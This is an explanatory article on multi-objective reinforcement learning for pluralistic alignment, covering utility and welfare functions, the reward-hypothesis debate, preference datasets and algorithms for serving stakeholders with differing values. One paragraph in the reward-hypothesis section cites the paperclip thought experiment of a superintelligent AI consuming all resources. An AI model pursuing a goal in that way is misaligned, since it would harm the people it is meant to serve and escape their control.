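# Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Pluralistic Alignment

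## The 2024 proposal and the ideas behind it

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from several reward scores instead of one. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of designing AI to serve people with different values, instead of one averaged set of preferences. MORL researchers have long worked on trade-offs such as power output against turbine wear in wind farms, or cure against side effects in medical treatment. Discussion of pluralistic alignment has centred on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward learned from people's comparisons of outputs. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that RLHF fits a model to the average preference and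 treats disagreement between people as noise.

In October 2024, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew et al., 2024) proposed MORL as a tool for pluralistic alignment. The proposed system would keep a separate score for each value, or for each stakeholder, meaning any person or group that uses the system or is affected by its decisions. People could then fix the trade-off between the scores by a stated rule, or choose it after training. Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale of Federation University Australia wrote the paper with Conor Hayes, Richard Dazeley and Hadassah Harland, and presented it at the Pluralistic Alignment workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper is a short overview with no new experiments. It contributes a mapping between two literatures, which depends on some older ideas about reward.

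### Rewards, returns and utility

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the way it responds to prompts. The return is the total reward a policy collects, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected return. Because expected return is a single number, two policies either tie or one is better than the other.

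MORL replaces the single reward with a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per objective. An objective may stand for a value such as safety or for one stakeholder's interests. Adding up the reward vectors R over time gives the return vector:

v = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Policies no longer have a clear order, because one may score higher on safety and lower on speed than another. The return vectors alone rank one policy above another only when it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one, in which case it Pareto-dominates the other. The Pareto front consists of the return vectors of all policies that no other policy dominates. Sometimes a single policy is best on every objective. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) examines when that happens for pairs of language-model objectives and when users need an adjustable balance.

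To rank the policies on the front, someone has to supply a utility function, a rule that turns a return vector into one number. A linear utility function multiplies each entry by an objective weight, which sets how much that objective counts, and adds the results. A non-linear function might instead take the smallest entry. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, advise designers to start from what they know about this function. If they know it in advance and expect it to stay fixed, the agent needs to learn only one policy. If they expect it to change, do not know it or cannot write it down, a multi-policy method is the better fit because it learns many trade-offs during training, so that someone can choose one afterwards.

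### A worked example

Suppose a system serves two people, Ana and Ben, and has three deterministic (non-random) policies. The policies' return vectors are (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), with Ana's return first. None dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front of deterministic policies.

If Ana's return has a weight of *w* and Ben's has a weight of 1 − *w*, the three policies score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects (4,4). An engineer who adjusts the weights to find a compromise will see the system switch directly from serving only Ana to serving only Ben. A utility function that takes the smaller of the two returns scores the policies 0, 0 and 4, so it selects the compromise.

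The system could also toss a fair coin before each episode (one complete run of the task) and serve Ana on heads and Ben on tails. The average return is (5,5), which is better for both people than the compromise of (4,4), but one of them gets 0 in every episode. Whether the coin toss is better than the compromise depends on whether the utility function is applied before or after returns are averaged across episodes.

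| Policy | Average return | Equal weights | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve Ana | (10,0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve Ben | (0,10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | (4,4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5,5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The MORL literature calls utility applied to average returns "scalarised expected returns", and the average of per-episode utilities "expected scalarised returns". In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) gave nearly the same example, with returns of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1) and the product of the two returns as utility, and found the same reversal. They recommended applying utility to average returns when the same user runs the policy many times and the gains accumulate, and using per-episode utility when each episode serves a different person or happens only once. For example,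 a patient who undergoes one course of treatment does not benefit from a good average. Per-episode utility therefore looks like the natural default for many pluralistic systems, but it is the less developed of the two. The 2014 survey found no work in the field that used it, and Hayes and colleagues still called it understudied in 2021.

Linear weights are enough in two situations. The first is when the stakeholders' utility is linear, for instance when every objective has a market price. The average and per-episode versions then agree, and designers can combine the vector into a single reward and use ordinary reinforcement learning. The second is when utility applies to averages and the system may randomise. Roijers and colleagues showed that designers then need only learn the policies that some set of weights would favour and mix them at random, as the coin toss does. Policies like (4,4)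 are needed when randomising is unacceptable, as it may be in medicine, or when each episode has to be tolerable on its own.

Non-linear utility requires more computation. Suppose the agent tries to maximize the smaller of Ana's and Ben's totals, and reaches a state where it can give them either (4,4) or (0,5). If they have so far received (3,3), it should give (4,4), for totals of (7,7). If they have received (5,0), it should give (0,5), because totals of (5,5) are better than (9,4). The best action depends on past rewards, but standard algorithms choose actions based only on the current state and rely on rewards adding up. Designers therefore have to include the running totals in what the agent observes, which makes the problem larger.

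In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), including Vamplew, distinguish utility of averages, of episodes and of single time steps. They argue that one problem can involve all three, which further complicates the choice of timing. In their example, a company assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. The most skilled worker takes an average dose of 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, and the other two would take 28 or 56. The midpoint of their curve for acute harm is 25, so on a daily view the skilled worker should always do that task. But thirty such days add up to 525, well past the midpoint of 400 on their curve for longer exposure. The three criteria led to different schedules in this example, and considering all the harms together led to yet another. Mertens and colleagues see a gap in the field because existing methods optimise for one timescale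 at a time.

### Is one reward number enough?

The case for MORL conflicts with the reward hypothesis, which has strong support in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, formulated the hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) went further and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. The paper did not deny that agents face several objectives, but it argued that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and treated multi-objective learning as a solution to special cases.

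Vamplew, Smith and colleagues answered them in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), which appeared in a journal in 2022. Four of the 2024 proposal's five authors wrote it with eight others, including Patrick Mannion. They pointed out that weighted combinations miss compromises like (4,4), and that a single number cannot represent a strict priority, such as putting safety first and using everything else only to break ties. They also reversed the argument about generality, noting that a single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vector rewards also work for single rewards, but not the other way round.

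The safety argument in the reply to Silver and colleagues is weaker. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that develops wide-ranging abilities to collect round pebbles, and the reply compared this to the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that consumes all resources to make paperclips. A vector reward protects against that outcome only if someone includes the neglected objective and gives it enough influence. The reply acknowledged that a multi-objective design would not guarantee a manageable superhuman system.

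An obvious objection is that once a utility function is fixed, even a non-linear one, each policy again has a single score to maximise. MORL researchers largely accept this. Roijers and colleagues treat reducing the objectives to one number as unavoidable, even when it happens only in the mind of the person choosing. The remaining disagreement is about whether that score can serve as an ordinary reward, given at each step and added up.

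*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a single scalar reward can represent a set of preferences. The preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility theory, plus a fifth about time. Completeness requires that any two prospects can be compared, with ties allowed. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that for any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step before two futures may weaken the preference between them but may not reverse it.

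In the Ana and Ben example, the minimum of average returns violates the independence axiom. Serving only Ana and serving only Ben both score 0, so independence requires a coin toss between them to score 0 as well, but it scores 5. No single reward, added up and averaged, can reproduce that preference. The average of per-episode minimums, by contrast, is an ordinary expected utility and satisfies all four classical axioms. A single reward can express it by measuring the change in utility at each step. Silver and colleagues' position therefore holds for this objective, provided the reward can depend on earlier steps.

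Other results show limits that apply even with a single stakeholder. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks that no reward based only on the latest step can express. In one example, an agent must take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues on philosophical grounds that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must also accept that all goals can be compared and measured on a common scale.

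For pluralistic alignment, the practical benefits of a vector matter more than whether a single number could in principle suffice. A vector makes an agent's decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it broke a vase. An agent with one score can answer only that swerving would have reduced value by 3.451 units. An agent with separate scores can answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then dispute either the estimate or the priority given to avoiding the dog. A vector also makes it easier to see alternative policies. An early study of clutch control in vehicles used one hand-built reward and got acceptable results, but a later study that tried several utility functions on the same task found better policies.

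The largest benefit is that people can postpone or revise the choice between trade-offs. An engineer who writes a single reward decides how much each stakeholder counts before anyone has seen the trade-offs. With a range of policies already learned, the people affected can compare real alternatives before choosing, and can change their minds later without retraining the system. This matters little when the utility function is known, agreed and stable, but it seldom is among people who disagree about values.

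### Three kinds of benchmark, and one combined agent

The 2024 proposal, by Vamplew and colleagues, builds on work by Sorensen and colleagues, who had named multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) as a way to avoid reducing everything to one score. Sorensen and colleagues also described three kinds of pluralistic benchmark, which test how well a model handles more than one objective. The proposal takes its structure from these benchmarks, treating them as a list of properties that a pluralistic agent should have. Sorensen and colleagues separately defined three kinds of pluralistic model, a classification that matters when comparing MORL with other approaches.

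A multi-objective benchmark reports a model's result on every objective separately. All models that no other model dominates share the top of its leaderboard. Evaluators may still combine the scores for a particular use, but they must do so openly, so that others can propose a different combination. MORL fits this kind of benchmark almost by definition, because its reward vector has one entry for each value. The proposal cites language-model work that already did something similar, including a project that trained separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness.

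A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can move between trade-offs on request. The evaluators pick a set of functions that combine the objectives. The model should score at least as well on each function when steered towards it as when steered towards any other. Adding up the scores over all the functions rewards both steerability and overall quality. If the set contained only weighted sums, a system that could serve Ana or Ben but never find the (4,4) compromise would get a perfect score. Sorensen and colleagues warned in general terms that the test should include the kinds of trade-off people will want in use. They knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models. In August 2025, *Steerable Pluralism* still found none and adapted two existing datasets instead, including a collection of dialogues annotated with moral rules of thumb. To provide steerability,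 the proposal uses the multi-policy method, which lets a user switch policies after training.

A jury-pluralistic benchmark models people instead of values. Each juror scores a response, and a welfare function (a utility function that combines the interests of several stakeholders) turns the scores into a single number. In MORL terms, each stakeholder becomes an objective, as Ana and Ben did above. Vamplew and colleagues also require the objectives to cover everything any stakeholder considers relevant, and the choice of policy to reflect the interests of all stakeholders.

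The steerable and jury benchmarks both assume that values can be traded against one another. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers who believe in plural values deny this. MORL can keep values separate during learning, but the system must still act on one policy, and that policy will favour some values over others.

The proposal's most ambitious step is to combine the three properties in a "fully pluralistic agent." Its objectives are values rather than individual people, because each person cares about several things at once and people weigh them differently. Each stakeholder has a personal utility function over those values, and a system-level function combines the resulting utilities. A multi-policy method would learn the range of trade-offs in advance, so the agent could adapt if any stakeholder's priorities changed.

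According to the 2024 proposal, no agent of this kind was known to exist. The nearest building block it identified was PRISM, a dataset in which a comparatively diverse group of participants rated language-model answers on several attributes and stated how much each attribute mattered to them. A personal utility function needs roughly this information, though PRISM is entirely in English and drew on online workers. The proposal also acknowledged that scale is a problem. Most MORL research handles two to four objectives, while a widely used psychological theory of basic human values lists ten, and a jury could have far more members.

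## Combining the interests of several stakeholders

The designer of a pluralistic MORL agent first has to decide whether the objectives represent people, as in the jury-pluralistic design, or values, as in the fully pluralistic design. Both designs need a welfare function to combine many people's scores into one number.

### One objective per person, or one per value

Vamplew and colleagues write both designs with the generalised Gini welfare function, which goes back to a 1981 paper by the economist John Weymark. The function sorts people's scores from lowest to highest, gives the lowest score the largest weight and adds up the results. For a jury of *n* stakeholders it is:

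G(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here v₍₁₎ is the worst-off stakeholder's return, and the number of objectives *d* equals *n*. The weights apply to positions in the ranking, so no particular stakeholder has an advantage. Vamplew and colleagues also mention an extension that lets designers prioritize certain stakeholders.

In the fully pluralistic design, v has one entry per value, and each stakeholder *i* has a utility function uᵢ that turns v into a personal score. The welfare function then sorts and weights those scores:

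G(v) = w₁u₍₁₎(v) + w₂u₍₂₎(v) + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎(v)

In the 2024 proposal, this sum has *d* terms, one for each value. It should have *n* terms, because there is one utility per stakeholder.

Suppose the values are safety and speed, and the agent can follow a cautious policy with returns of (8, 2) or a fast one with returns of (3, 9). Ana puts a weight of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on speed, so her utilities are 6.8 for the cautious policy and 4.2 for the fast one. Ben has the opposite weights, so his are 3.2 and 7.8. With Gini weights of 0.7 on the lower utility and 0.3 on the higher, the cautious policy scores 4.28 and the fast one 5.28, so the fast policy is chosen. If Ben later adopts Ana's priorities, both of them get 6.8 from the cautious policy and 4.2 from the fast one, so the cautious policy is chosen instead.

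A jury of a thousand people needs a thousand objectives, far more than most MORL methods can handle. A fully pluralistic agent could serve the same people with ten values, and adding another person would require only a new utility function, provided the ten values covered everything that person cared about. But the designers have to list those values and find out how each person weighs them, whereas a jury needs only an overall score from each member.

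### Two rules that favour the worse off

Suppose Carla joins Ana and Ben. Policy A gives the three of them returns of (9,8,1), and policy B gives them (5,4,4). A has the higher plain sum, 18 to 13. Gini weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give A a score of 0.6×1 + 0.3×8 + 0.1×9 = 3.9 and B a score of 0.6×4 + 0.3×4 + 0.1×5 = 4.1, so B ranks higher under the Gini rule.

Nash welfare, the other rule in the 2024 proposal, multiplies the returns and takes the *n*th root. It also ranks B higher, with ∛80 = 4.31 against ∛72 = 4.16. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) argue for it in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* using an imaginary delivery company. Its agent completes more deliveries overall while service to some places gets worse. When engineers raise the reward weights for those places, the agent neglects others.

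Fan and colleagues place Nash welfare in a family of power means, which raise each return to a power *p*, average the results and take the 1/*p* root. A *p* of 1 gives the ordinary average, and as *p* falls the rule pays more attention to the worse off. It becomes Nash welfare as *p* approaches 0 and the minimum as *p* approaches minus infinity. Nash welfare and the Gini rule both satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle: if a better-off person transfers some utility to a worse-off one, and the transfer is smaller than the gap between them, welfare rises. (For Nash welfare this requires positive returns.)

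### Comparing one person's score with another's

The arithmetic above assumes that a point means the same for Carla as for Ana. Suppose instead that Carla's scores are on a scale ten times as large, perhaps because the model that estimates her reward has a wider range.

| Rule | A | B | A, Carla × 10 | B, Carla × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 18 | 13 | 27 | 49 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
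| Gini (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Nash welfare | 4.16 | 4.31 | 8.96 | 9.28 |

The Gini rule switches to A because Carla now looks like the best-off person under A. She still prefers B, so the larger numbers hurt her under this rule, whereas they help her under the plain sum. Only Nash welfare gives the same choice on both scales, because the change multiplies both products by 10. Fan and colleagues count this as a practical advantage because designers do not have to tune the relative scales of the rewards.

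But if Carla really gains ten times as much as the others, Nash welfare ignores that too. It also depends on where each person's zero is set. Adding 0.2 to both of Carla's original scores switches Nash welfare's choice to A, by 4.42 to 4.38, and a single score of 0 makes the whole product 0. Language models are especially exposed to this problem because someone has to choose the zero for each learned reward. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, note that people's comparisons of responses carry information only about differences between rewards, so adding a constant to a learned reward doesn't change how well it fits the data.

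The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison between people: level (is Carla worse off than Ana?), unit (does Carla gain more from a change than Ana does?) and zero (is Carla above or below some baseline?). The minimum rule needs only levels, and the plain sum needs only units. The Gini rule needs both, because it ranks people and then adds up their scores. Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Designers who reject all such comparisons face Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for ranking three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

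One way to get a common scale is to score each person's best outcome as 1 and their worst as 0. According to the encyclopedia, this approach has trouble with expensive tastes and with people who have adapted their wishes to poor circumstances. When there are only two policies, it also hides differences in how much each person has at stake. Policy A's scores become (1,1,0) and B's become (0,0,1), so the Gini rule picks A by 0.4 to 0.1, while Nash welfare is 0 for both. Measuring resources, such as income or hours of care, makes comparison easier, though people differ in what they can do with the same resources.

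### Who sets the weights

In the original example, the Gini rule selects B only when the weight on the worst-off person exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it selects A, which scores 4.7 against 4.2 for B. There is no mathematical reason to choose 0.6 over 0.5, but that choice decides whether Ana and Ben give up 8 points between them so that Carla can gain 3. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) likewise finds that the behaviour of welfare-based alignment methods depends strongly on the welfare function.

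Vamplew and colleagues doubt that designers can write a utility function in advance that represents everyone. They expect such a function to describe the population's average preferences and neglect minority views. They propose instead to learn many policies and let stakeholders choose one by consultation or a vote. They concede that this would take time and would have the known limitations of voting systems, including that people can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences. It may be more workable for stakeholders to vote occasionally on the weights and leave the agent to apply them.

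Developers who don't deliberately choose a rule for combining people's preferences still end up using one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, the standard way of learning one reward from pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. It tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate.

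*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) starts from consequences instead of weights. When people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, a planner can limit the harm to any individual or group, then derive a training procedure that maximises total welfare within that limit. The paper illustrates the method with real preferences on topics including kidney allocation, charitable food distribution and language-model responses. In the example with Carla, a guaranteed minimum of 3 points per person would select B, while a minimum of 1 would allow A. Most people would probably find such a guarantee easier to debate than a Gini weight of 0.6.

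### Keeping score after deployment

Non-linear rules generally require an agent to keep running totals of past rewards. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that such an agent needs rewards for as long as it operates, because it cannot update the totals without them. The field had overlooked this difference from ordinary agents, which no longer need rewards once they have finished learning.

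In one example, the agent's first step brings a reward of (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability. It then chooses between a further (4,0) and a further (0,4), and its score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward picks the opposite one and always finishes with (4,4), scoring 4. An agent that sees only its current state guesses wrong half the time, finishing with (8,0) or (0,8) and scoring 0, so it averages 2.

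Memory also helped in a larger test. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) simulated the management of sea otters and the abalone they eat, with one objective per species. An agent that kept running totals outperformed an otherwise similar agent that did not.

Rewards are easy to supply in a video game or in online trading. They are harder to supply for robots, because researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle fluids may measure success with thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors that a customer's home lacks. For an agent that serves several people, the rewards record how much each person has benefited, and the operator would have to keep measuring this.

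Vamplew and Foale suggest a learned reward model as a substitute for unavailable rewards, but warn against adding one only at deployment. In their example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2,2), whichever reward the agent actually received. The agent would have no experience of a total of (2,2), so it could only guess. If it also has a safe route that always yields (3,3), it should take that route and score 3. Designers who know rewards will be unavailable should therefore train the agent with the reward model from the start, so it learns to prefer the safe route.

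Agents do not need this memory in some tasks, such as those where rewards arrive only at the end of an episode. A chatbot that receives one set of scores for each complete response is an example, as long as its designers want each response to be fair by itself. If they want it to be fair to its users over many conversations, it does need the totals.

The difficulty of computing a good policy also depends on whether designers apply the welfare function to each episode or to average returns. Fan and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy for average per-episode Nash welfare in every case, even in small environments with no randomness. Their proof treats each state as an item and each action as giving that item to one user, which turns the task into a known hard problem of dividing indivisible goods. For average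 returns, an efficient method exists in small environments. Fan and colleagues still chose the per-episode version because they did not want to call a policy fair if it was unfair in every episode.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that designers should apply welfare to expected returns, because the welfare function is non-linear and the per-episode version therefore cannot guarantee fairness. This argument is weak, because non-linearity explains why the two versions differ but gives no reason to prefer either. Their own method also does not follow this recommendation. It adds the running totals to the state and rewards the agent for each increase in welfare, and their theorem shows that these rewards add up to the expected welfare of each episode. That equals the welfare of expected returns when every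 episode turns out the same, but not in general.

The method leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a second network that shifts its choices towards fairer actions. It needs the separate rewards and their running totals at deployment. In the otter and abalone simulation, the adjusted agents kept the scarcer species at higher levels than any alternative did. Results were less encouraging in a harvesting task with four crops. Adjusting an agent trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, raised its total reward from 700 to 804, but the return from its least-harvested crop rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. An agent trained with the Gini rule from the beginning had a lower total, 483, but got 52 from its least-harvested crop.

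### Groups with their own priorities

Xiong and Singh brought a design close to the fully pluralistic one to language models in February 2025, four months after the proposal. Their objectives are qualities of a response, such as harmlessness, and all groups share the same reward models. Each group has its own objective weights αᵢ and its own power *p*, and it scores the rewards rᵢ with a weighted power mean:

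R = (Σ αᵢrᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*), with *p* ≤ 1

Each group also has a threshold, and its target set contains every reward vector that scores at least that high. Xiong and Singh define two goals, "consensus" and "aggregation". Under consensus, the model's average reward vector should come as close as possible to the region where all the target sets overlap. Aggregation allows groups to fall short by different amounts. It squares each group's distance from its target set and combines the results into a "malfare" score, using group weights and a power *q* of at least 1. A larger *q* gives more influence to the least satisfied groups. The group weights raise the same political question as the Gini weights, which designers have to answer separately.

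Training a model directly on a non-linear score is expensive, and developers would have to repeat it whenever a group changed its mind. Xiong and Singh replace it with a series of linear problems:

1. Estimate the model's current average reward on each objective.
2. Find the nearest point in the target region.
3. Turn the direction towards that point into a set of objective weights.
4. Find the best policy for those weights, and repeat.

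The fourth step needs no further training if developers already have one model tuned for each objective, because an existing technique can combine the models' output probabilities according to the weights. Xiong and Singh also propose estimating a group's weights from how often its members name each objective as the main difference between two responses.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small open language model from Meta, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With one group, a *p* of 0.5 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, their model was 0.015 from the target set. Two methods based on linear weights were 0.078 and 0.103 away, and direct training on the non-linear score was 1.314 away. The margins were much smaller for harmlessness and humour, where the better linear method was nearly level at three of the five weightings and slightly ahead at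 one of them.

In 7 of 10 settings with two groups, the consensus method came closer to the target than a variant of max-min RLHF, which trains a model to raise the lowest score. But five of the 10 settings involved no conflict between the groups. In the tests with harmlessness and helpfulness, the second group asked only that both rewards be at least 0, which the first group's target set already required, so the distances to the target were within 0.001 of those for a single group.

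In the tests with harmlessness and humour, the second group did add a real demand, because it wanted both rewards to be at least 1. The consensus method did best in three of the five settings. With equal weights, it ended 0.708 from the target, compared with 0.429 for the max-min variant. With a weight of 0.7 on harmlessness, it ended 0.619 away, compared with 1.342 for the max-min variant. Xiong and Singh did not report a test of the aggregation goal. Their groups were combinations of weights and thresholds that they chose themselves, without data from actual groups of people.

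## Learning a range of trade-offs and letting users choose

Invented groups, like those in Xiong and Singh's tests, are enough to compare algorithms. To serve real people, developers need to know how responses score on each value, which gives them the reward vector. They also need to know who gave each rating to estimate each person's utility function. Many preference datasets include neither, because they record only which of two responses an annotator preferred overall.

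### Feedback for each value and each person

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) introduces PRISM, the dataset that the 2024 proposal singled out. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then put a question to up to four models, gave each answer an overall score and continued the conversation with their favourite. Afterwards they rated that favourite on each quality and indicated how much each quality had influenced their choice.

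The main gap for MORL is that people rated individual qualities only for their favourite answer. A reward model for creativity also needs examples of answers that people found uncreative, but PRISM has only overall scores for the rejected answers. The sliders are also a doubtful source of objective weights, because what people declared important in the survey correlated only weakly with their ratings after a conversation. The topic, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation. The sample also leans towards white, Western and educated people.

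PRISM gives a good reason to offer people a choice. In the sample designed to represent the United States, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when it appeared beside other models. Kirk and colleagues concluded that we should not expect any single model to satisfy everyone in a population.

Newer datasets fill some of the gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset collected at Meta that has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes individual preferences easier to estimate. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. But annotators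 picked an overall favourite out of four answers and explained 44% of their choices in words, rather than scoring the answers on each value.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers people choose between are too alike, a problem that more annotators would not solve. A separate reward for a value is of little use if the training examples hardly differ on it. When a typical model wrote four answers to an everyday question, at least one of them reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. The team also had an AI judge relabel PRISM's answers by which one better fitted a given value, such as tradition or self-expression, and fine-tuned models on the results. These models beat the originals on that value only slightly more often than chance. Models trained on the more varied answers won about 70%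 to 90% of the time.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn the social survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 examples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Using these examples, a simple classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from 78% of the time, compared with 89% using the original survey answers and 20% by guessing, so the examples preserved much of the variation between countries. But the people surveyed never saw the responses, and everything is in English.

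MultiPref is closer to the format that MORL needs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs of responses, with separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and researchers can group the judgements by annotator. HelpSteer2 originally gave only average scores, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that an update includes each annotator's ratings. The shortage of data has eased since 2024, but the datasets with the widest range of people record overall preferences, and MultiPref's separate judgements cover general qualities of a response, not contested values such as tradition. Developers also cannot easily pool the data because, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, different datasets use incompatible attributes.

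### Learning values and groups together

Two of the proposal's authors, Vamplew and Dazeley, have since helped to develop an algorithm that learns value scores and people's priorities at the same time. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people in a society largely agree on what a value means but differ on how much it matters. Their algorithm therefore learns one shared reward vector, several groups with different objective weights, and a policy for each group. It works from comparisons between trajectories, which are records of the situations an agent met and the actions it took. Each person states which of two trajectories is better on each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm has five steps:

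1. Fit a first version of the reward vector, the groups and their weights to a fixed set of comparisons.
2. Let the agent act in its environment, using the weights of a randomly chosen group, and store what happens.
3. At intervals, ask some of the people to compare pairs of the new trajectories.
4. Move each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, then adjust the reward vector and the weights.
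5. Train a policy network that takes the weights as an input, and return to step 2.

The new comparisons in step 3 matter because rewards fitted to old examples can fail on behaviour that nobody has judged. An earlier version of the algorithm without this step produced incompetent policies in both test environments.

In the first environment, a firefighter in a burning building balances professionalism (following best practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The team simulated 15 people, three for each of five weightings. In the second, a car balances reaching its destination against pedestrian safety and comfort (avoiding bumpy roads). For this test, the team simulated 28 people and used 14 weightings.

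The main measure was representativeness, which is the share of a person's overall comparisons that their group's weights reproduce. Averaged over everyone, the algorithm scored 0.968 in the firefighter task and 0.908 in the car task. PbMORL, a rival method that learns policies across the whole range of weights, scored 0.922 and 0.890. The algorithm was also better at learning what the values meant. In the car task, its safety scores agreed with 88% of people's comparisons, compared with 75% for PbMORL. The algorithm needed only four to six groups to cover the 14 weightings.

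These results come from favourable conditions, because the simulated people all shared one reward vector and had linear weights, as the algorithm assumes. Linear weights cannot select a compromise like Ana and Ben's (4,4), so people who want one would fit badly into any group. Even under these conditions, only 47.1% of the group policies in the firefighter task were on the true Pareto front, though most of the others came close. The figure for PbMORL was 40.8%. Sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy.

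The algorithm learns most of what the proposal's fully pluralistic agent requires, but it does not combine the groups' interests. Separate policies suit a product that each person uses alone, but firefighters working in the same building have to follow one plan. They would still need a welfare function or a vote to choose it.

### Choosing a policy after training

When each user can have their own policy, the simplest approach is to list the available policies with their return vectors and let the user pick. This assumes that users can tell from these scores how each policy will behave. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika et al., 2026) gives a small example where they can't. A submarine balances the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. There are treasures on both its left and its right, so two policies can have nearly the same scores but head in opposite directions.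 If the waters on one side were hostile, users couldn't tell from the scores which policy to avoid.

To find such cases, the team recorded 50 runs of each policy and trained a neural network to place runs with similar behaviour close together. They then checked whether neighbouring policies on the Pareto front also behaved similarly. On two measures where 1 means full agreement, the submarine example scored about 0.5, while two simulated robots scored between 0.94 and 0.99. In the more realistic tasks, a policy's scores on the objectives were therefore a good guide to its behaviour on average. But among 160 policies for a hopping robot, two neighbours on the front moved very differently. One lunged forward with large movements, while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly.

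The tool flags such pairs, but people have to decide whether the difference matters. This is a serious limitation for pluralistic systems, because a feature the designers never thought to score may be important to one group of users. Showing users a few examples of each policy's behaviour alongside its scores would help.

The agent can also choose for the user and watch how they respond. Vamplew and colleagues cite a 2023 agent, built by Hadassah Harland and others, that learns a set of policies and observes the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what the user wants and switches to a policy that fits.

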